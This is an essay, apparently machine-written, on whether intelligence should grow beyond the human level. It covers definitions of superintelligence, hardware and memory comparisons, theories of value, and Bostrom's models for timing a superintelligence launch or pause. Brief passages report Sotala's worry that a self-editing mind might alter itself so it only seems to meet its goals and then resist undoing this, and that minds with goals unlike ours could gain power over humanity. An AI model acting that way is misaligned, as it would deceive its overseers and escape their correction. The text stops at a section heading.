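# Whether intelligence should grow beyond the human level, and what that growth is worth

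## What the question asks

Philosophers, futurists and AI developers disagree about whether intelligence should grow beyond the human level, and about how much the world would lose if it did not. Advocates of growth consider the human level an arbitrary place to stop. Natural selection shaped the size and speed of the human brain under constraints such as the width of the birth canal, and advocates see no reason to think those constraints mark the point where more intelligence stops being worth having. Some opponents think the human level is worth keeping because it leaves people in charge of a world they can understand. Others do not object to greater intelligence itself but think it dangerous to pass the human level before anyone knows how to do so safely. Some people also doubt that greater intelligence would be worth nearly as much as its advocates suppose.

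One organisation can hold parts of several of these positions. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. It thinks society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

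### Intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence

Writers in this debate mostly use "intelligence" to mean the ability to reach goals across many settings. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, counts any "complex behaviour that is conducive to reaching goals" as intelligent, which includes the behaviour of a program that does one thing well. The more common definition also requires breadth. A chess program reaches one goal in one setting, while a capable person can learn chess, run a shop and plan a journey through an unfamiliar country. Whether this ability forms a single scale is disputed. The definition requires neither consciousness nor goals that anyone would endorse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, developed the point about goals into his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost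 any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal.

Human-level AI is an artificial system that does roughly the full range of human mental work about as well as a capable person. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Definitions of superintelligence vary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defines it as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Researchers at Google DeepMind compare it with teams of specialists instead of individuals, and their comparison includes research that now takes people years, as Mediafax reported in *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*. They also place the two levels on a continuum, so a system could move gradually from one towards the other without crossing an obvious line.

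The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at problems that divide into parts. Adding members or organising them better improves it. According to *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, the collective must perform far beyond any present cognitive system across many very general domains. Existing companies and universities therefore do not qualify. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, as humans can do work that chimpanzees cannot.

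These forms make "the human level" harder to define. Suppose engineers build a machine that reasons exactly as well as a good human scientist, then run a million copies of it at high speed. No copy would have a thought that a human couldn't, but together they would plausibly be both a speed and a collective superintelligence. Anyone who wants intelligence to stop at the human level therefore has to say whether the limit applies only to the quality of thinking or also to its speed and quantity.

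AI in late 2026 has passed human experts on some tasks but remains unreliable on others, including some that most people find easy. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found it with the help of the company's model Claude, as Hindustan Times reported in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Four days later, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported how 18 models did on 544 elementary prompts, one of which asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five got 96 to 98 per cent right in a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to get every repeated run and every close variant right. The test probably overstates how often models fail at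 easy things, since the team built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested models on 100 day-to-day tasks set among messy files, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5 per cent of attempts. Newer models are still uneven. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He added that its gaps no longer come down to simple errors, which fits poorly with what Kelly and colleagues found, at least for questions about pictures. An OpenAI researcher claims that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that it struggles to work out what its user wanted.

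### What could grow, and what halting could mean

Machines are the usual candidates for growth, partly because computer hardware does not have the limits that bodies place on brains. Humans could also become more intelligent, through drugs, gene therapy, implants or the selection of embryos. Bostrom estimated that choosing the more promising of two embryos could add about 4 IQ points, and choosing the best of a thousand about 24, with larger gains over several generations. A posthuman is a being, biological or artificial, with capacities well beyond the present human maximum. Civilisation might also grow more intelligent without any change in its members, if people organised their research and decisions better.

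Someone can favour one of these and oppose another. A person who fears superintelligent machines may be happy for her grandchildren to be much cleverer than she is. She may also accept machines far more intelligent than she is, provided that they don't displace people, and still reject succession, the replacement of humanity by artificial minds as the main bearers of civilisation.

Halting can also mean several things. A permanent stop is a decision never to let intelligence grow past the human level. A delay is a halt that its supporters intend to end once some condition, usually safety, is met. A proposal's name doesn't always show which it is. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed in the US Congress in 2026, takes the form of a delay. It would halt development until the country had a Cabinet-level department to oversee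 and test the research.

A twenty-year delay would give up whatever greater intelligence would have brought in that time, and there is some chance that growth would never resume. A permanent stop would give up everything greater intelligence would ever have brought. Many supporters of delay accept the losses from waiting because they want to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of the future's value. But because that definition includes lost value, an advocate of growth can reply that a permanent stop would itself be an existential catastrophe. Whether the reply works depends on how much of the future's value requires minds above the human level.

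Another option is slower growth, and OpenAI proposes a version of it. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and the proposal would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. That limit could rise as safety techniques earn more confidence and as human capabilities grow, so enhancing people would be one way to allow more capable machines. The rule needs a measure of intelligence, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It is unclear whether perplexity tracks the ability to reach goals across many settings closely enough for setting thresholds.

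Governments could also ban general systems above the human level but allow specialised ones. A specialised system might design proteins or prove theorems far better than any person and be useless for everything else. This option would appeal to anyone who wants the products of greater intelligence without a rival to human judgement. However, some of the most impressive results come from general systems. The model Alpöge worked with, for example, was an internal version of Claude, whose public versions write code, plan businesses and converse.

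### Four ways in which intelligence could be worth something

People who call greater intelligence valuable can have any of these in mind:

1. It could be worth something through what it produces, such as medicines, proofs and better decisions. This is instrumental value, worth as a means to something else. How large it is depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a mind or a society achieves when intelligence increases and everything else stays fixed.
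2. It could be good for the being that has it, by making that being's life go better.
3. It could have final value, worth for its own sake, so that a universe with great minds in it would be better than one without them even if nobody gained from the difference.
4. It could give its bearer greater moral status, which is the degree to which a being's interests count in their own right.

Unlike the others in this list, moral status adds nothing good by itself. It changes how much whatever happens to the being matters. If a posthuman's interests count twice as much as a human's, then her pleasures and injuries both count double.

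A mind that proves theorems no human can prove shows how much these can differ. The nearest real case is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge said he pointed the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics, as IBTimes Australia reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Fields Medal winner James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands the result. But a human chose the direction, so this is not a pure case of a theorem beyond human reach. Alpöge also thinks the argument might become much simpler,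 according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and people may then be able to follow it.

The instrumental value of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis does not depend on whether the machine that found it is conscious. Number theorists have published many results that assume the hypothesis, and a correct proof would establish those results without the assumption. But if the machine has no conscious experience and no other kind of welfare, the discovery did it no good. It would then have no interests for moral status to apply to, however good it was at number theory.

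Final value is harder to judge. Someone who holds that knowledge is good for its own sake has to decide whether a certified proof that nobody understands is that kind of knowledge. Maynard was "super excited" by the news, but AI's role in finding the proof struck him as "slightly unsatisfying". His reaction may suggest that mathematicians also value understanding, which a proof does not always bring. A defender of final value might answer that the machine understands the proof even if people do not, but checking that the proof is correct provides no evidence of this.

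A conscious mind with the same powers might exist alone on a distant computer, taking deep pleasure in its theorems and never communicating one. It would produce nothing for anyone else, but its life may still go extremely well. Another prover might supply the world with useful theorems and suffer over each of them. Its instrumental value would be high, but its own life would be bad. If its intelligence gives it greater moral status, its suffering also matters more than the same suffering would in a human being. In that case, more intelligence could make the outcome worse overall.

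This affects which kind of halt to choose. Someone who wants only the theorems can accept a ban on general systems, as long as specialised provers produce the proofs. But if she values the life of the prover, the same ban may rule out nearly everything she hoped for.

### Who has to benefit

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether growth would make the world better, because they may differ over whose benefit counts. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On the impersonal view, an outcome can be better even if it benefits no one who would otherwise have existed.

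Suppose eight billion people are alive now, and each will have a life worth 70 on some scale of wellbeing whatever happens. If intelligence stops at the human level, ten billion further humans will follow them, also at 70. If it grows, ten billion posthumans will live instead, each at 100. The two later populations are equal in size, so neither outcome can be better because more individuals live, but they have no members in common.

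On the person-affecting view, neither future is better. The people alive now fare the same in both, and everyone else exists in only one of the two, so growth makes no one better off. On the impersonal view, growth is better, and someone who adds up wellbeing will put the gain at 300 billion units (ten billion lives, 30 units each). Now suppose the transition lowers the wellbeing of each of the eight billion people alive now by one unit. On the person-affecting view, growth is then worse, because it harms some people and benefits no one who would have existed anyway. The impersonal gain falls only slightly, to 292 billion units.

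The person-affecting view can favour growth. If greater intelligence led to treatments that raised every living person from 70 to 75, both views would favour growth. Growth through enhancement is also good for a child who will be born in either case and could have a better life because of greater abilities.

The example also assumes that posthumans would live at 100 rather than 70, and therefore that greater intelligence is good for the being that has it. Without that assumption, the two futures are equal on the impersonal view as well, unless greater intelligence has final value or confers greater moral status.

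## The argument from computers' speed and memory

The best-known case for going beyond the human level starts from hardware. Brains are slow, small and hard to copy, and computers are none of these things. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Biology set the human level of intelligence. Heads had to fit through the birth canal, bodies could spare only so much energy for the brain, and neurons are slow.
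2. Computers do not have these limits.
3. Minds running on computers could therefore become much more intelligent than people.
4. What such minds could do would be very valuable.
5. Stopping at the human level would therefore forfeit that value.

The argument's best-known advocates each supply part of it. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to design better ones, and those to design better ones still. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, was more concerned that humans were approaching their intellectual limits and would stay "cut off from the larger ideas" beyond them, which is close to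 step 5. Even prodigies, he wrote, learn no more than twice as quickly as everyone else. Platt's *Superhumanism* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec making a similar complaint, that a person lives just long enough to start figuring things out before the brain deteriorates.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a careful version of step 3 in *The Singularity* (2010). If people build human-level AI by a method they can easily improve, such as machine learning, then improving the method should soon produce something more intelligent than any human. Reproduction doesn't meet this condition, because it already creates human-level intelligence but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses.

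### How much faster a machine could think

Bostrom compared the components of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, while computers can send them optically at the speed of light. A signal travels at most 12 centimetres along an axon in a millisecond, and light travels 300 kilometres in the same time. A computer could therefore be vastly larger than a brain without signals taking longer to cross it.

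Minsky's example was a mind a million times faster than ours. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this mind would do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds. An hour would seem longer to it than a human lifetime.

One tick of a processor's clock does less than a thought, however, and probably less than a single neuron firing. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes, for illustration, that a computer needs 1,000 transistor operations in sequence to reproduce one neuron spike. That would reduce Bostrom's ratio from ten million to ten thousand, which would still transform what a mind could do in a day.

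| Times faster than a person | Time for a year of thought | Output of someone who types 60 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 days | 10 words a second |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 1,000 words a second |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 10,000 words a second |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 1 million words a second |

Current language models write faster than people, but nowhere near a million words a second in a single stream of text. Most produce text a fragment at a time and need billions of calculations for each fragment, so a processor's high clock speed does not make their thinking proportionally fast.

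Clock speeds also don't measure how much a brain does at once. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each passed on one signal a second, the total would be 50,000 times what a two-gigahertz processor could do at one operation per cycle. Good expected computers to gain a millionfold advantage in pulse speed, but because the brain does so much at once, he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with many parts working at the same time. He allowed that it might not, since neurons are unreliable and some of the brain's activity may be duplication that a machine with reliable parts wouldn't need.

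AI chips now do many calculations in parallel, but nobody knows how many a mind needs. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012) collected estimates ranging from 10¹¹ calculations a second, for a mind that need not imitate the brain, to 10²⁵ for a detailed copy of one. A computer that performs 10²⁰ calculations a second could run a billion minds at human speed if the lowest estimate is right, but only one mind at a hundred-thousandth of human speed if the highest is right.

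Energy is another limit. The brain uses about 20 watts. If a machine equal to one scientist needed 10 kilowatts, a million such machines would need 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Step 2 is right that skull size and metabolism don't constrain computers, but other things do.

### Memory and the rate of human behaviour

How human and computer memory compare depends on the kind of memory. Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. The psychologist George Miller's classic estimate, which *Artificial Stupidity* repeats, is that it holds seven items, plus or minus two. A computer can keep millions of items ready for use.

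For long-term memory, Minsky relied on Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and were later tested on what they remembered. Nobody retained more than about two bits a second for any extended period, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options. Someone who learned at that rate for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would retain about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. At that rate, memorising the complete works of Shakespeare would take about four years. Minsky admitted that the experiments do not much resemble real life. He also had no good estimate for skills such as painting and skiing, but he saw no reason why the limit should not apply to them.

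The brain may have room for far more than people ever learn. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper bound on its capacity, found by multiplying the number of synapses by about five bits each. This gives about 60 terabytes, or 160,000 times Landauer's total for a lifetime. If these figures are even roughly right, people are limited by how much they take in, and adding storage alone would do little for them. Good also put more weight on retrieving memories than on storing them. He thought a computer could already store the ten million statements a person might learn in a lifetime, but that retrieving the right ones as easily as a human does would probably take a massively parallel machine.

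People also act slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10-bit figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. For a typist, it counts which key she presses but not how hard she presses it. English is so predictable that each character is worth only about one bit, so a typist reaches about 10 bits a second by typing ten characters a second.

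Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* compares this with the 8 million bits a second of a high-quality YouTube stream. The comparison isn't like for like, because most of the bits in a video describe the colours of pixels and don't decide the outcome of any task. Information produced at a low rate can also be very valuable. Picking one of a thousand equally likely approaches to a problem takes only 10 bits, even if a mathematician needs a year to pick well. Alpöge's choice of a direction for the Riemann project may have taken no more than 10 bits.

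The finding is better evidence that people can pursue very few things at once. Zheng and Meister ask why we can think about only one thing at a time when the brain has billions of neurons, and they regard the gap between input and output as unexplained. A machine need not have this limit. It could follow many lines of thought at once and compare them, which could improve its judgement as well as its speed.

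### Copying, sharing and editing

A mind on a computer is a file that can be copied, which may matter more than its speed and storage. A person usually needs two or three decades of growth and education before doing productive work, and Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States costs $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. Anyone with suitable hardware could copy a trained digital mind quickly, paying only for the hardware.

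In 1962 B. V. Bowden objected on British television that there was no point in building human-level machines, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but thought that doubling the spending would probably buy ultraintelligence. Another answer is that machines can be copied. The first might cost far more than a person, but the thousandth copy might cost much less, and it would start work already trained.

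Digital minds could also share what they learn. Sotala points out that if a skill can be separated from the rest of a mind, one mind could master it and pass it to all the others. Engineers can already do something similar with neural networks by training identical copies on different data and combining the resulting changes, so that every copy gains from what each one learned. Human surgeons have to teach each other an operation through demonstration and practice.

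Finally, people could edit a digital mind, or it could edit itself. Sotala imagines making thousands of copies, changing each in a different way, testing them over a long period and keeping the best. An edited mind might never get bored or tired, and might lack some human biases. He also warns that a mind might alter itself so that it only seems to be achieving its goals, and then not want to undo the change.

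These advantages would be larger if minds are easy to understand. Copying a mind requires no understanding of how it works, but sharing a single skill or removing a single bias does. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no simple theory behind it, Sotala expects improvement to be slow. Copying also has a weakness, because a million copies of one scientist would share her blind spots and might all miss a mistake that someone among a million different people would catch.

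### Does better hardware make a better mind?

Step 1 could be true without supporting step 3. Skull size and the supply of calories may have limited the brain's growth, but a larger brain might have been no more intelligent. Good noted an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. But Sotala cites studies finding that brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Size seems to help, but how a brain uses its neurons also matters.

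An opponent could also claim that intelligence can't rise much above the human level, either because nothing can be much more intelligent or because no easy path leads upwards from minds like ours. Chalmers mentions both possibilities and finds neither very plausible. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution, which was not directed at producing the best possible mind, had stopped exactly where improvement ends. The physical limits on computing are also remote. Sotala cites a calculation that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second, while *Artificial Stupidity* gives Bostrom's estimate for the brain as at most 10¹⁷. Nobody knows how to build anything close to that computer, but the calculation makes it hard to argue that physical limits prevent intelligence from exceeding ours.

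It is harder to show that speed and memory would raise intelligence. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame give the simplest argument that they would, which is that a human brain emulated on a computer with much more speed and memory would be more intelligent than any human. Chalmers would reject part of this, because he treats speed and intelligence as independent, so making a mind faster and changing nothing else does not make it more intelligent. He also thinks that emulation alone would not lead past the human level, though fast emulated researchers might find another route. Bostrom, by contrast, counts a sufficiently fast human-like mind as a speed superintelligence. They disagree much more about what to call the fast mind than about what it could do.

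A chess program can search faster than its opponent and still play worse. The same slides describe a match of 100 games in which Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero searched 80,000. Stockfish searched almost 900 times as many, but AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, and was much better at telling which positions deserved attention. Minsky's account of understanding fits this result. He thought that a person understands something only when she can represent it in several ways, so that she can try another when one fails. A mind that had only one way of seeing a problem, and got stuck because of it, would still get stuck if it ran a million times faster, only sooner.

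But if methods matter so much, machines can improve by using better ones. Sotala cites a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This was one well-defined problem, and progress on general intelligence may not follow the same pattern, but the example suggests that the argument relies too heavily on hardware. Minsky, quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, found it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". The hardware comparisons support him only in part. They give good reason to think that minds well beyond ours are possible, but much weaker reason to think that more computing power would be enough to create one.

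### From ability to value

Facts about neurons and transistors do not show that greater ability would be good. Step 4 is a separate premise, and some of the writers who supplied the earlier steps recognized this. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much. But he also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant. His famous remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make applies only if the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

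Someone who expects such minds to do great harm can accept the first three steps, replace step 4 with the claim that what they would do is terrible, and conclude that stopping at the human level would prevent it. The orthogonality thesis makes this reply possible, because it allows a very intelligent mind to have almost any goal. Sotala, who gives the longest list of digital advantages, presents them mainly as reasons for concern, because minds with goals unlike ours could end up with more power than humanity.

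Chalmers adds that people care about particular abilities, such as doing science, making weapons, bringing about peace or being happy. Greater intelligence might raise some of these much more than others. He finds it easier to believe that an intelligence explosion would greatly improve science than that it would greatly increase happiness. An advocate therefore has to say which benefits she expects and why intelligence would increase them faster than it increases the dangers.

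She also has to say who would receive them. Minsky regretted that people are cut off from larger ideas, but they would still be cut off if only a machine had those ideas. Maynard's mild dissatisfaction with the Riemann proof is a small example of this problem. Minsky proposed that people replace their brains with better ones and regard intelligent machines as their children. Those who want to remain biological would need the machines to explain their findings, some of which might be impossible to explain.

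### What fast human-level minds could do

The step from 4 to 5 also assumes that human-level minds could not supply the same value. This assumption may be false if a halt limits only the quality of thinking, since engineers could still run a million fast copies of a good scientist.

At a thousand times human speed, those copies would do a billion scientist-years of thinking in one year. A thousand human scientists working for a century do 100,000 scientist-years, which the copies would match in under an hour if the work could be divided perfectly among them.

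Most work can't be divided completely into parts that can be done in parallel. Amdahl's law, which Sotala uses to compare serial with parallel computing, gives the speed-up from dividing a task among n processors as 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the fraction of the task that they can do in parallel. If a tenth of a research project has to proceed one step after another, f is 0.9, and even a million minds would finish it only about ten times sooner than one. Running each mind a thousand times faster speeds up every step, including those that have to wait for earlier ones, so the two advantages together give a speed-up of about ten thousand. This applies only to the thinking, since experiments and construction would still take time. As Sotala notes, extra processors can also take on larger problems even when they can't finish the original one sooner. For example, if a million minds would gain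 little by all working on one disease, they could work on thousands of diseases instead.

This weakens the argument for going beyond human-level intelligence. If the aim is to cure diseases or design better batteries, fast human-level minds might achieve much of what advocates promise, and a limit on quality alone might sacrifice relatively little.

The advocate's best reply is that some achievements require better thoughts, and no number of ordinary ones is enough. A million chimpanzees working for a million years would not discover calculus, and there may be ideas as far beyond us as calculus is beyond them. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took a similar view in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought that without superhuman minds, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

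The comparison with chimpanzees may exaggerate the gap. People have writing, mathematics and computers, so they can break an enormous problem into pieces small enough to check. Someone who read a line of Alpöge's 17-million-line proof every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to finish it, or 47 hours at a thousand times the speed. But she might finish without understanding why the theorem is true, because keeping the whole argument in mind may take a larger working memory than any human has. Speed is enough if the value lies in having the theorem, but if it lies in understanding and the proof never becomes much simpler, a limit on the quality of thinking could put that value permanently out of reach.

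Broader limits would sacrifice more of the benefits. A government that restricted speed as well as quality would still get large numbers of trained minds, but would lose most of the advantage on work whose steps must be done in order. If it also restricted how many copies could run, machines would add little to what people can already do, and the halt would prevent nearly all the gains claimed in the argument.

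## What a permanent stop would cost the living and future generations

A permanent stop could deprive people alive now of longer and better lives. It could do the same to future generations, and could also reduce their number or bring humanity to an end sooner. The losses to each group need separate estimates, because a fifty-year delay hardly matters to a civilisation that lasts a million years, but most people now alive would die before it ended.

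### Surgery and life expectancy

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who already exist. Bostrom compares AI development to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but she can expect to live only a few months. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health. Bostrom thinks humanity faces a similar choice, since 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, though others doubt that it could.

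His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, and keep it there, so that people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years whenever x is below 97 per cent.

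The general condition allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below

1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. When the yearly risk of death is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If quality stays the same, the threshold is again 97 per cent. If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 per cent.

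These bars are so high mainly because the model assumes an end to ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, taking life expectancy from 40 to 60, the bar would be 33 per cent if quality of life stayed the same and 67 per cent if it doubled. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that he had picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. He wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even at quite high risk, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite.

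In Bostrom's model, the "never" option leaves people with the 40 years they have left now, but a stop at the human level could still allow a great deal of medical progress. The model also cannot show how much of the gain requires minds above the human level, because Bostrom declines to define where artificial general intelligence (AGI) ends and superintelligence begins.

Bostrom's formula can be adapted to a case in which a government limits only the quality of machine thinking. If large numbers of fast human-level researchers then raised life expectancy to 700 years, going further would increase it only if the additional risk were below 50 per cent. If they raised it to 1,260 years, the threshold would be 10 per cent. At 1,400 years, no additional risk would be worth taking for the sake of longer life. A stop that also restricted the speed and number of machines would leave life expectancy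 much closer to 40 years, and the loss would be much closer to the one Bostrom describes.

### How long the living should wait

Few people who fear superintelligence think the only options are now and never. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which safety research reduces the risk while people wait, and ordinary deaths continue in the meantime. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed proportion each year, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). The rate r is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. The launch date that maximises life expectancy is

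T = (1/r) · ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

or immediately, if the formula gives zero or less. This amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

For example, suppose the risk that the launch fails is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. It also exposes each person to a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch, but that matters only in the half of cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, the gain from each further year shrinks and the loss grows. They become equal after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 per cent.

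| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The published table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reported the error, and the corrected value matches the formula.

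Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer gains little. When it is very slow, people die faster than the risk falls, so the main effect of waiting is that fewer of them live to see the benefits. Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still reduces it meaningfully.

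In the model, an early launch can be best whether safety research progresses quickly or slowly, but it is far more dangerous when progress is slow. At 1 per cent progress a year, the best launch date carries a 69 per cent chance that everyone dies. Even so, slow progress is often not a reason to wait, because the people counted in the model are going to die anyway.

### Discounting, quality and aversion to risk

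The 1,400 years count in full only if a person values a year of life in the distant future as much as next year, and many people value it less. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of present life, while the 40 years people already have are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Discounting also lengthens the best delay, from 9.4 years to 11.3 if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

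A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. In the same case, the best wait is 6.7 years if each year is twice as good, and 4.1 years if each year is ten times as good. But even if life after a successful launch were infinitely good, people would do better to wait as long as the gain from safety research outweighed the loss from death and discounting. In this example, that is true until the risk falls to about 34 per cent.

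The effect of discounting also depends on how good later life would be. If it is no better than present life, an impatient person waits longer because she has less reason to gamble for extra centuries. If it is twice as good, she wants the improvement soon, and raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the wait in the example from 7.7 years to 5.7.

Bostrom also allows for people who value each extra year less the more years they have. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. His main version of this model uses a measure of risk aversion from health economics, which lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. But even this version implies that a person would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double the total (discounted) value of her remaining life. If most people would refuse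 that too, the model understates how cautious they are.

### A pause near the human level

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. He supposes, for illustration, that risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, at 25 per cent a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. The best pause in this model often lasts between a few months and a little over a year, though in some cases with high initial risk it lasts about six years.

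If decision-makers could also control how quickly AGI arrives, hurrying would often be their best choice under the model. In one scenario, AGI would arrive in five years by default and the initial risk is 50 per cent. The best plan is to reach AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the default date. Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The result depends on the burst of progress, for which he offers plausible reasons but no measurements.

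The length of the pause can also depend on test results. In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time they have reduced its risk by a further fifth. A system with a 30 per cent risk fails a test 30 per cent of the time. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. These tests are too crude to distinguish reliably between risks of 10 and 20 per cent, but they help identify systems that are clearly very dangerous.

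Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause could go wrong in practice. It could come too early, and people could lose patience before the time when it would help most. Development could move to secret programmes or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift work from civilian to military laboratories. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ended. Enforcing the pause could require a powerful system of control that pushed the world towards totalitarianism.

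The last item on Bostrom's list is that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. People often put off something unpleasant each time it comes due. Even if nobody procrastinates, the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks an international ban is especially likely to become permanent this way, because development could not continue anywhere else. A leading company that pauses alone faces less of this risk, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up.

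The list gives no probabilities, so it does not show that pauses would do more harm than good. Bostrom acknowledges that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Who among the living loses most

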